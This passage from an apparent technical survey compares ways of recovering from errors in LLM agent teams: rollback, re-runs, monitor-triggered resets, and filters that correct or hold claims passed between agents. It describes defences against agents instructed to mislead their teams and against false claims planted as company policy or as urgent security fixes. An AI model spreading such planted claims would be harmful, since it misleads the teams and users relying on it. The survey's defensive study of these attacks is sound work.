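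The recovery rate also depends on whether the agent can see what went wrong. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a system that returned error messages and allowed up to three retries. On one set of reading questions, the system rescued 76.9 percent of a small Qwen model's failures that had produced a visible error signal, but only 1.3 percent of those that had not. Nearly all of the rescued answers had simply been in the wrong format. On spreadsheet tasks, the rescue rates were much closer, at 21.5 percent with a signal and 17.4 percent without one.

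In 96 comparisons across four models and six benchmarks, adding this kind of feedback never lowered the score by 5 points or more. A likely reason is that an error message usually appears only when an action has failed, so runs that are going well are not interrupted.

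## Rolling back and re-running after an alarm

After an alarm on the researcher agent's note, the system can roll back, which means restoring the run to a point before the error and continuing from there. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) distinguishes this from a retry, which regenerates only the current step and keeps everything before it. If the writer agent has already copied the number 1,240, a retry of its paragraph will probably repeat the number because it starts from the same note. A rollback to before the researcher wrote the note gives the researcher another chance to read the right column.

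### How a rollback works

A rollback depends on saved states, called checkpoints. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint before each decision the agent's model makes. Each checkpoint holds the agent's context and the files in its working folder.

When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it reads a list of what happened after each checkpoint and picks a checkpoint to return to. The system then restores the context and files from that point. It reuses the earlier tool results from a log, so no tool runs twice. It adds a short note about what the abandoned attempt showed, such as which explanations turned out to be false, and the agent continues from there.

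Zhuang and colleagues tested this with a GPT-5.4 agent on 82 engineering assignments. Each assignment had 5 to 12 requirements, which a hidden program checked in order. After each submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run ended when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
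| Full rollback | 87.8% |
| Rollback without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rollback without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Rollback without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

An incomplete rollback can therefore be worse than none. If the system restores the context but not the files, the agent will be wrong about what is in its folder. If the system leaves out the note, the agent may repeat the mistake.

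The choice of checkpoint matters too. In one task, the agent repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. An agent that carried on couldn't recreate the originals. One that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. Rolling back to just before the faulty command restored the files and kept the repairs, and the agent finished the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents completed 78.7 percent of tasks when they continued, 70.8 percent when they restarted, and 83.1 percent when they rolled back.

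With several agents, the system has to roll back every agent that has used the faulty claim, including the writer that copied 1,240.

The system also needs a limit on re-runs. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to three re-runs of failed customer-service tasks. On the banking tasks, the first re-run produced 74 percent of all repairs for one model and 84 percent for another, so more re-runs would probably have added little.

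### What a rollback can't undo

If the writer agent has already emailed the briefing to the city council, restoring its context doesn't unsend the email. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting steps from an agent's context doesn't undo the files it wrote or the requests it sent. The system also has to remove the abandoned steps from the session history and from any long-term memory, or the agent may load them again later.

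Commercial tools restore only part of this. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a rewind deletes files created during the session and restores modified ones. According to Google's documentation, its rewind feature restores the state of the current session but not data stored for the user or the whole application, and it doesn't manage external systems.

Re-running can also repeat an action that the first attempt completed. Payment services often guard against duplicates by rejecting a second request with the same reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this protection fails after a rollback, when the model writes a new reference number and the bank accepts the request as a new payment. The paper reviewed 12 major agent frameworks, and none guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. In one reported case, a team of agents built with CrewAI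 ran twice and sent its emails again.

A system can reduce this risk by recording each irreversible action and reusing the recorded result during the re-run, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends. That survey found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. A system can also hold outgoing actions in a buffer until a check approves them, which reduced irreversible mistakes in a study cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. For the briefing, the email would stay in a queue until the reviewer had compared the draft with the table.

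### Resetting a conversation between agents

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested resets on teams of agents playing a detective game. In the main version, one agent has a description of the culprit and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone or 31 turns pass. A wrong accusation by one confused agent loses the game for both.

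The monitor measures how uncertain an agent's model is when it writes a suspect's number. One measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is about 0.10 if the model gives one suspect a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, and about 1.10 if it divides the probability equally among three suspects. Two other statistics describe the shape of the distribution.

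Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 210 games to predict whether a game would succeed, using these measures and the turn number. When the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold, the system erased the conversation and restarted the game. As a control, they reset games at random, with the reset probability that worked best on a separate set of games. The table shows the share of games won, averaged over three or four rounds of 180 games.

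| Model | No reset | One random reset at most | One reset by the monitor at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.9% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

Random resets added at most 2.6 points, so most of the gain came from resetting the right games. Extra turns don't explain the gain either, since games with Qwen averaged 31.7 turns with the monitor and 34.3 with random resets.

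Allowing a second reset raised the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points. Llama had the largest gain, 17.4 points over no reset, in a harder version with 14 suspects and up to two resets.

In another version of the game, all the agents know the suspects and each holds a few facts about the culprit. One reset by the monitor added 4 to 7 points, and a second added nothing. For Qwen, random resets produced more than half of the monitor's gain.

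The second environment, GovSim, is a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish. After each round the remaining fish double in number, up to the original maximum, so the stock lasts only if the agents limit their catch. The system couldn't put back fish that agents had already caught, so it could reset only the latest discussion. With an older Qwen model, the stock lasted all 12 rounds in 7 of 20 games without resets and 11 of 20 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4o preserved the stock in every game with or without resets. Its efficiency in using the fish rose from 69.1 to 76.0 percent with resets, but the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers report no random resets for this environment.

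They also weakened the monitor and the reset separately, using Qwen in the main detective game.

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Best monitor, restart of the game | 70.1% |
| Second-best monitor, restart of the game | 69.3% |
| Worst monitor, restart of the game | 62.0% |
| Best monitor, reset of only the flagged agent's step | 56.6% |
| No intervention | 59.8% |

Resets triggered by the worst monitor did no better than random resets. With the best monitor, resetting only the flagged agent's step did slightly worse than not intervening, though the difference could be chance. The agent probably faced the same misleading conversation again. The gain therefore required both good detection and an effective reset.

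The researchers read 50 conversations that had triggered the monitor. They found a recognizable problem in 76 percent, most often false information, and saw nothing wrong in the rest.

A simple model explains why a restart can tolerate such false alarms. Suppose every fresh attempt at a game succeeds with probability s, and the monitor flags a share h of failing games and a share f of sound ones. A restart then recovers h · s of the failing games and disrupts f · (1 − s) of the sound ones, so

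change in success rate = (1 − s) · h · s − s · f · (1 − s) = s · (1 − s) · (h − f)

Restarting helps whenever the monitor flags failing games more often than sound ones. If s is 0.6, even a perfect monitor could add only 24 points with one restart. Qwen's gain of about 10 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 between h and f.

When games differ in difficulty, the formula applies to each game separately, so restarting hard games doesn't help if the monitor only detects that they are hard.

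The models in these experiments date from 2024, and the method requires access to token probabilities. The detective game also has no lasting side effects, so restarting it only adds turns.

### Why a plain re-run is the right control

A model's output varies between attempts, so some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any diagnosis. Counting every success after a diagnosis as an effect of the diagnosis therefore overstates how much it helps. The right comparison is a re-run without the diagnosis, from the same checkpoint and with the same number of attempts.

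Dubey made this comparison on 55 wrong runs flagged by the checks that recompute totals and look for missing tool calls. The system rolled each run back to the last step where the agent gathered facts, then let it continue under different instructions. Dubey repeated each version three times and graded the answers with a separate program.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered | Extra model calls per recovery |
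|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% | 5.8 |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check therefore recovered 29 points more than a plain re-run. It was the only one of five responses that clearly beat the plain re-run after Dubey corrected for testing several at once. The fifth response, an adaptive policy, recovered 21 percent. Dubey compared each response only with the plain re-run, so the experiment doesn't establish that naming the check works better than a general instruction.

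Giving the agents the computed values worked no better than naming the check, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. The agents already had the necessary facts in their tool results and mainly had to add them up correctly. In the system for checking chemical claims, by contrast, the model often lacked the fact and could correct its answer only after receiving it.

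Across all 120 runs in the set, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52 to 73 percent. It recovered 25 runs, and it broke none because the checks had raised no false alarms. All 25 recoveries count for a company deciding whether to install the whole system, but the plain re-run shows that restarting the agent with no added information would have recovered about 9 of them.

In 25 live runs with injected errors, Dubey found that re-running helped only when the agent had drifted from its goal, where it fixed four of five cases. Re-running didn't help with a broken tool, because calling the tool again gives the same broken result. Stopping was the useful response there, and the system ended loops after 10 steps instead of 30.

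### Making a diagnosis last through the re-run

AgentTether adds a more detailed diagnosis. It links the steps of a failed run that share information, and two anomaly detectors pick out unusual parts. Another model then traces the failure back to its cause and writes instructions for the next attempt. The full version also monitors the re-run and repeats those instructions if the agent departs from them.

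Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent using Qwen3.7-max had failed. Every method had up to three re-runs.

| Response to the failure | Retail, 26 tasks | Airline, 14 tasks | Banking, 83 tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-run | 88% | 57% | 27% | 43% |
| Evaluator's feedback on the outcome | 85% | 64% | 20% | 39% |
| Agent's own reflection on the failure | 88% | 71% | 27% | 45% |
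| AgentTether, instructions at the start only | 92% | 79% | 47% | 60% |
| AgentTether, full version | 96% | 79% | 59% | 69% |

AgentTether repaired 96 percent of failed retail tasks, but plain re-runs alone repaired 88 percent. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − q)³, which is already 88 percent for q = 0.5. On banking tasks, plain re-runs usually failed, and the diagnosis made a much larger difference. It also helped GPT-5.4, which repaired 65 percent of its failed banking tasks with the full version and 17 percent with plain re-runs.

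The diagnosis again depended on good detection. One of the anomaly detectors was trained on 21,143 successful runs on other tasks. Without it, the repair rate on banking tasks fell from 59 to 28 percent, about the same as for plain re-runs.

Even correct instructions became less effective as the agent worked. Zhao and colleagues examined 173 re-runs that received instructions only at the start. Right after receiving them, 99 percent of the agents were following the instructions. The share that had not yet violated one fell to 71 percent by the fifth tool call and to half by the thirteenth. This explains why repeating the corrections during the re-run helped most on the long banking tasks.

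All these repair rates were measured on runs that the benchmark had already marked as failed, and the re-runs stopped as soon as one succeeded. A company without such a reliable check would sometimes re-run correct work, and it wouldn't know which of several attempts to deliver.

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate monitor model, rather than a verdict from the benchmark, to detect errors. The monitor reads an agent's output while the rest of the workflow continues. If it detects an error with high confidence, the system rolls that agent back and gives it a diagnosis, instructions for correction, and the failed output as an example of what to avoid. With a small Qwen model as the agent and a small Llama model as the monitor, the average score on four tests rose from 69.9 to 74.4 percent.

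Part of that gain came from having the agent reason step by step. On two of the tests, the system averaged 69.0 percent without step-by-step reasoning or the exchange of diagnoses. Adding only the diagnoses lowered the average to 68.3 percent, while adding only the reasoning raised it to 71.5. With both, it reached 72.2. Liang and colleagues suggest that the failed output in the context confuses a model that doesn't reason through it first. These differences are small, and the study had no plain re-run as a control, so it doesn't show how much a second attempt alone would have achieved.

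### Testing a suspected step by replaying the run

A rollback can also test whether a flagged step caused the failure. In the bus example, a developer can change the researcher's note from 1,240 to 420, keep everything before it, and re-run the writer and reviewer. If the new briefing is correct, the note was probably the cause. If the briefing still fails for another reason, such as a missing section, correcting the note wasn't enough.

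Rolling back and re-running tests directly whether an error was decisive. Human labels are less certain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labelled runs in Who&When and considered the labels uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error.

DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan. For each part, a model names a suspected error and rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent. The system then replays the run three times from that point. Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as validated if at least two replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two replays but made little or no progress. The table covers runs by Magentic-One.

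| Tasks | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, tasks in Who&When | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, other easy tasks | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, DoVer tested the hypothesis that the web agent had failed to find a data file by instructing it to open the file. The agent had already opened it, and opening it again didn't help. Many tests were inconclusive because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. For example, the web agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that ability and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

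Replays succeeded 18 percent of the time on the first two sets of tasks, 28 percent on the third, and 49 percent on maths problems in another framework. Asking a model to revise the final answer after reading the whole log recovered none of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When, so returning to an earlier step was important.

But Ma and colleagues didn't compare these results with unchanged replays from the same step. If an unchanged replay succeeded 16 percent of the time, as in Dubey's experiment, at least two of three replays would succeed by chance about 7 percent of the time. If it succeeded half the time, half of all suspicions would appear validated even if every one was wrong. A validated suspicion also doesn't show that the step was the only cause, because they found that several different changes could each rescue the same run.

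Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) use replays in *EDGE* to find out which errors lead to others. They repair one error, replay the rest of the run, and have a language model judge whether a later error disappears. They found, for instance, that repairing a formatting error reduced later failures to handle context. A developer could use such links to decide which error to fix first, though Hou and colleagues leave a repair system to future work.

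The replay returns the original tool results even if the repaired agent would have run a different search. This isolates errors that spread through the agent's reasoning but misses those that spread through its tools. The calculation also doesn't subtract how often the later error would disappear in a replay without the repair. Every run used for a given link originally contained the later error, so random variation can only make the link look stronger.

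### Why these re-runs helped when other interventions did harm

In Dubey's experiment, every flagged run had already produced a wrong answer, so a re-run could not spoil a correct one. Rollback also carried little risk in the runs that Zhuang and colleagues studied, because the agents were already likely to fail. From 50 states in which an agent had become stuck, 8 percent of attempts succeeded when the agent continued and 30 percent when it was rolled back.

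The critic tested by Vasudev and colleagues flagged far more runs that would have succeeded anyway. Of the HotpotQA runs in which it intervened at least three times, 46 percent or more would have succeeded without it, so intervening would do harm unless at least that share still succeeded. The critic predicted failure from unfinished work, whereas Dubey's checks compared a finished answer with the tool results behind it.

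Barbi and colleagues also acted on predictions, but wrong predictions did less damage because a restarted game had roughly the same chance of success as a new one. The critic's rollback undid only the latest action and used up some of the agent's limited steps. It also gave no specific diagnosis, while Dubey's most successful message named the failed check.

Even when a run is reliably known to have failed, a system can interfere too much during the re-run. On the banking tasks, AgentTether's corrections during the re-run rescued 13 tasks that the initial instructions alone had not, but lost 3 that those instructions had repaired. The system intervened an average of 11 times per rescued task and 29 times per lost task. In the lost tasks, it repeatedly issued warnings around an action that the task required, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent kept making new plans instead of carrying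 it out.

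## Correcting or excluding messages between agents

A rollback lets the agent that made an error try again. A system can instead change what the other agents receive from it. In the bus example, a filter between the researcher and the writer could replace 1,240 with 420 before the writer reads the note, so no agent would have to repeat its work.

### What each intervention risks

Suppose the researcher has correctly written 420, but a detector flags the note anyway. The damage from this false alarm depends on the response.

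| Intervention | Effect on the team | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the message | The writer never receives the note | The briefing has no fleet size, or the writer guesses one |
| Removing the agent | The researcher takes no further part in the run | The team also loses the researcher's later work |
| Rewriting the claim | Another model replaces the number | A right number may become a wrong one |
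| Lowering the agent's weight in a vote | The researcher's answer counts for less, or not at all | A right majority may become a tie or a minority |
| Holding the claim until a check clears it | The writer waits | Time and computation, if the check is reliable |

A wrongly rewritten message is harder for the writer to notice than a dropped one, because the writer sees a plausible number instead of a gap.

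Lowering a flagged agent's voting weight does less damage than ignoring its vote when the detector is wrong, but it also corrects less when the detector is right. Suppose the right answer is 420, three of five agents give it, and the other two answer 1,240. If the detector wrongly flags one of the three, ignoring its vote produces a 2–2 tie, while halving it leaves the right answer ahead by 2.5 to 2. If instead only two agents answer 420 and the detector correctly flags two of the three that answer 1,240, ignoring the flagged votes makes the right answer win by 2 to 1, while halving them produces a tie.

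### Revising a step before others read it

*Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MASC, which checks each step as soon as an agent finishes it. A small language model turns every earlier step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and the role of the agent that wrote it. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, takes the task and these embeddings as input, and a trained layer turns its output into a prediction of the next step's embedding. MASC then compares this prediction with the embedding of the step the agent produced.

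MASC needs the history because a wrong step in isolation looks much like a sound one. In Who&When's runs by automatically assembled teams, the average wrong step was only 0.25 away from the average sound step, while the typical distance among sound steps was 1.45.

Early in a run there is little history to predict from. MASC therefore also learns a prototype, a single embedding that represents a typical normal step. The anomaly score of step t is

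s(t) = α · ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + β · (1 − cos(x̂ₜ, p))

Here x̂ₜ is the predicted embedding, xₜ the actual one and p the prototype, while α and β weight the two terms. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

The second term compares the prototype with the predicted step. It depends only on what happened earlier, so its value is the same whether the researcher writes 1,240 or 420. Only the first term could differ between the two notes, but their embeddings would probably be almost identical.

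If the score exceeds a threshold, a correction agent receives the task, the flagged output and the earlier conversation. It either replaces the output or declares that no correction is needed, and the other agents read only the result. A false alarm therefore adds a model call but doesn't necessarily change the output. However, the correction agent gets no new evidence, and all the agents in the tests ran on GPT-4o mini, so the correction agent probably shared many of the other agents' misconceptions.

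On the Who&When runs, MASC's AUROC was 0.778 for the hand-built team and 0.756 for the automatically assembled ones. The best alternative, a classifier trained on labelled steps, reached 0.729 and 0.672. When MASC also had the right answer to the task, its AUROC fell to about 0.69 in both sets, and Shen and colleagues don't explain why. They describe the detector as learning only from normal runs, but every run in Who&When failed, and they don't say how they obtained normal runs.

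They measured the effect on task accuracy separately, using six tests of general knowledge, maths and programming. The table gives averages recalculated from the individual scores, because one published average doesn't match those scores.

| Arrangement of the team | Without MASC | With MASC | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.53% | 85.95% | +1.42 |
| Every agent connected to every other | 83.16% | 84.85% | +1.69 |
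| Random connections | 85.33% | 86.41% | +1.08 |
| Debate | 87.53% | 88.89% | +1.36 |

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of team and test, which would be unlikely if MASC had no effect, but the gains were small. The MMLU test had only 153 questions, so the gains there amount to one to three more correct answers. MASC might help more when teams make more errors. In a separate experiment, one agent that gave misleading answers lowered a team's accuracy by up to 51.9 points, but the study doesn't test how much of that loss MASC would prevent.

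The study has no version in which MASC flags steps without correcting them, but the plain teams serve the same purpose. The comparison still doesn't separate the benefit of correcting the right steps from the benefit of extra model calls. A second experiment helps separate them by keeping the correction step and changing the detector that triggers it. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K across three arrangements.

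| Detector that triggers a correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, so no corrections | 87.10% |
| Language model that judges each step | 86.24% |
| Classifier built on a large language model | 86.25% |
| Classifier built on a small language model | 87.59% |
| MASC | 89.56% |

With two of the three alternative detectors, the same correction step did slightly more harm than good, so extra calls alone don't guarantee a gain. The differences between detectors could reflect how often each one triggered a correction, which the paper doesn't report, as well as whether it chose the right steps.

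### Removing an agent from the discussion

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents a discussion as a graph that grows with each round. Each node is one agent's answer in one round, and edges connect it to the earlier answers that the agent read. Like LumiMAS, GUARDIAN uses an autoencoder. It scores each answer by how poorly the autoencoder reconstructs the answer's content and connections.

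The method removes every agent that scores above a threshold, according to its formula, but in the examples it removes the highest-scoring agent after a round. The network keeps training on the remaining graph during the discussion, so it doesn't need separate healthy runs.

In one example, four agents disagreed about a maths problem. GUARDIAN first removed an agent that the researchers had instructed to mislead the others. The remaining three still disagreed, and GUARDIAN removed one that had made an error of its own. The last two agreed on the right answer. If GUARDIAN had removed a sound agent by mistake at either step, the answer would have depended on two agents, one of them faulty.

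The study also tested two defences that check messages without removing any agents, both from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, a 2025 paper by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues. A challenger is an ordinary agent with added instructions to question the messages it receives. It labels each one safe or unsafe before starting its own task. An inspector is an additional agent that intercepts messages and rewrites those it considers wrong. A challenger that mistakes a correct message for a faulty one can disregard it, whereas an inspector that makes the same mistake can replace the message with a wrong one.

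The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o when one of four agents was malicious. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. The DyLAN framework selects agents during a run and stops once they agree, but has no dedicated error detector.

| Method | MMLU | MATH | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without a defence | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
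| Challenger | 45.2% | 49.3% | 20.8% |
| Inspector | 38.6% | 44.7% | 22.9% |
| DyLAN | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% |

The challenger lowered accuracy on MMLU by 25 points and the inspector by 32, possibly because their prompts encouraged false alarms. The challenger's prompt stated as fact that a malicious agent was taking part, although three of the four agents were sound.

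GUARDIAN did far better than plain debate, but only 1.4 to 2.1 points better than DyLAN. Each test used 100 questions, repeated three times, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement over debate may therefore come from choosing agents and stopping early, which DyLAN also does. The study did not include a version that scores agents without removing them or one that removes agents at random, so the gain can't be credited to removing the right agents.

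Good detection also didn't guarantee accurate answers. Zhou and colleagues report a detection rate, which measures how often the flagged agent was in fact faulty and gives early rounds more weight. With GPT-3.5, this rate was highest on FEVER, at 92 to 95 percent, but accuracy was only 33 to 35 percent, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. On a test about scientists' biographies, the detection rate was 67 to 72 percent and accuracy was 88 to 96 percent.

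Excluding too many answers can leave a team with none. One baseline used SelfCheckGPT to drop suspicious answers. In discussions without a malicious agent, it got only 3.6 percent of FEVER questions right with GPT-4o, far below what guessing would get. Its final vote counted only answers that passed the check, so the score was probably low because few did.

### Correcting sentences and ignoring votes

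Removing an agent also discards its true statements. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, which corrects individual sentences instead. After each round, a language model reads every agent's answer, judges whether each sentence is factually correct, and gives its confidence in each judgment. For each sentence it judges wrong, it also explains the error and writes a corrected statement.

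In STAR, an agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence values for its wrong sentences. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR sends the other agents a corrected version of the answer and excludes the agent from the final vote. STAR never gives a suspect's vote partial weight, so its results don't show how well that would work.

Because the threshold is low, an agent can lose its vote over a single doubtful sentence. In one example, the checker approved two sentences but marked the third as wrong with a confidence of 0.4, which was enough to exclude the agent's vote. Long answers are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the checker wrongly marked 3 percent of sound sentences with a confidence above 0.3, it would flag about 17 percent of sound six-sentence answers.

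The tests used teams of five agents, two of which were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy when those two agents worked separately, averaged over three models. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard isolate whole agents, while ARGUS uses a reviewer to correct misinformation. LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Defence | MMLU | CommonSenseQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 29.9% | 24.0% |
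| Challenger and inspector | 64.0% | 47.3% | 31.7% |
| ARGUS | 66.4% | 47.3% | 34.2% |
| BlindGuard | 68.3% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| G-Safeguard | 70.2% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| STAR | 80.2% | 72.7% | 57.1% |

Across both settings, with the two agents working separately or together, STAR had the highest accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons. G-Safeguard was most accurate in the other three, all on LogiQA. It led by 2 points or less in two of them and by 11 points in the third (52.0 to 41.0 percent). A likely reason is that an argument can consist of true sentences and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Checking individual facts can miss this error, while isolating the agent removes the whole argument. In larger teams of seven, STAR matched or slightly exceeded G-Safeguard on every LogiQA comparison.

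Here, combining the challenger and inspector improved accuracy in all 18 comparisons, whereas in the GUARDIAN study each role on its own often lowered it. The two studies used different models and teams, and each tested the roles as baselines for comparison with its own system, so neither is a good guide to how well the roles can work.

Unlike GUARDIAN's tests, STAR's tests separate the effects of two interventions based on the same detector. The table shows averages across all 18 combinations of model, test and setting.

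| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No defence | 33.0% |
| Ignoring suspects' votes only | 45.0% |
| Correcting sentences only | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

The first row is also the result that detection without intervention would give. Most of the gain came from correcting messages during the discussion. Ignoring suspects' votes helps less because it happens at the end, when the sound agents may already have adopted the wrong answer.

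The checker writes the corrections itself, so it is another source of right answers. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would have risen if the checker had answered the questions or joined the vote instead.

Luo and colleagues found that STAR caught more than 70 percent of the malicious agents in every test, but they don't report how often it flagged harmless ones. Without that rate, the result is hard to judge, because STAR could flag up to three of the five agents in a round, and choosing three at random would catch 60 percent of the malicious agents on average. Every team contained malicious agents, so the tests also don't show how much STAR harms a team without any. STAR used about twice as many tokens as an undefended team, while ARGUS used nearly eight times as many.

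### Holding a claim until a check clears it

Xie and colleagues built a filter to interrupt the contagion they modeled. It goes further than STAR by holding claims back before other agents read them. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed in the run. Claims that follow from the record pass, but any that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. The whole message waits until the sender responds. To prevent a deadlock, the filter removes the contradictory claims after a set number of failed attempts and lets the rest through.

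Most new claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The filter's fast mode passes these on labeled as uncertain. The balanced mode checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as one that combines the others' results, and the strict mode checks all of them. In the bus example, fast mode would send the researcher's note to the writer with that label, while strict mode would look for evidence first.

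Errors in the record can cause false alarms. Suppose the check finds 1,240 in the table and, without accounting for the column heading, wrongly confirms that 1,240 buses are in service. If another agent later reports the correct number, 420, the filter will flag it as a contradiction and send it back.

Xie and colleagues tested the filter by planting a false claim in three frameworks. The table gives averages over three ways of presenting the claim, including as company policy and as an urgent security fix.

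| Defence | Final product free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Filter, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

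AGrail kept the false claim out of most final products, but usually by preventing the team from producing anything usable. AGrail would have looked successful if only the spread of the claim had been measured. The filter did much less damage because it acts on single claims and prompts a rewrite. Fast mode provided most of the benefit, and strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens to gain another 5 points.

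Self-review kept the false claim out of at most 19 percent of final products when the claim came with an official-sounding justification. The filter was also less reliable in LangGraph, where all three modes kept the supposed security fix out in only 76.7 percent of runs.

Another test nearly isolates the value of detection. When Xie and colleagues kept the screening and checks but switched off blocking and rewriting, 3.1 percent of runs ended free of the claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence. The average run used nearly five times as many tokens (34,991 instead of 7,365). The test didn't include the complete filter for comparison, and its conditions may have been harder than the average of the main tests. But even the strict mode's worst result in the main tests was 76.7 percent. This large difference is strong evidence that the flags were useful only because the system acted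 on them.

### Matching the correction to the error

A filter that always requests a rewrite may apply the wrong remedy. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, argue that the response should depend on the kind of failure. The system should rewrite the query if a search found nothing useful, compare the agents' reasoning if they disagree, limit the answer to what the evidence supports if the evidence is weak, and ask for clarification if the user's request is ambiguous.

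*DIG to Heal*, by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), looks for such differences in the pattern of messages. It records whether each agent uses, delays, forwards or discards a message, which can reveal lost subtasks or duplicated work. The remedy is to reassign the lost subtask or stop one of the agents duplicating work.

Sakib and Das don't test their matched corrections. In their experiment, two older models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered 266 quiz questions about computing and revised their answers after reading each other's reasoning. The table shows the combined results for three subjects.

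| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 37 of 45 | 6 of 221 | 83.1% to 94.7% |
| Gemma-2 | 14 of 21 | 10 of 245 | 92.1% to 93.6% |

Phi-3 gained much more because it had more wrong answers to correct and a better model to learn from. It could have reached 92.1 percent by copying Gemma-2's answers. On networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected five wrong answers but changed six correct answers to wrong ones after receiving the weaker model's reasoning.

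The paper proposes measuring how much two agents' reasoning differs and treating a large difference as a warning. But in the experiment, the models exchanged reasoning on every question. It therefore doesn't compare a detector with and without an intervention, and the gains show only the effect of sharing reasoning. Sharing reasoning only after a warning might have avoided some of the 16 spoiled answers, but it would also have missed some of the 51 corrections.

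### Corrections that arrive late

A check takes time, and the agents may have changed their views before its result arrives. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models what happens when the correction still responds to the old error. The paper first appeared in June as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*. A September revision made the title more cautious and corrected or withdrew some of the original claims.

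In the model, agents hold numerical estimates, and the error e is the distance from the truth. In the simplest case, all agents share one estimate and only the correction changes it:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − b · eₜ₋d

Here d is the delay in rounds and b is the strength of the correction. With b = 0.8, the correction subtracts 80 percent of the error from d rounds ago. In the table's invented example, the agents estimate that 520 buses are in service, but the true number is 420.

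| Correction | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.8, no delay | 520 | 440 | 424 | 421 | 420 | 420 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| b = 0.3, two rounds late | 520 | 490 | 460 | 430 | 409 | 397 | 394 | 397 | 404 |
| b = 0.8, two rounds late | 520 | 440 | 360 | 280 | 264 | 312 | 424 | 549 | 635 |

With the strong late correction, the estimate is nearly correct after one round. But the correction keeps responding to the original error for two more rounds and pushes the estimate far too low. Later corrections then push it too high, and the swings grow. A weaker correction also overshoots, but its swings fade.

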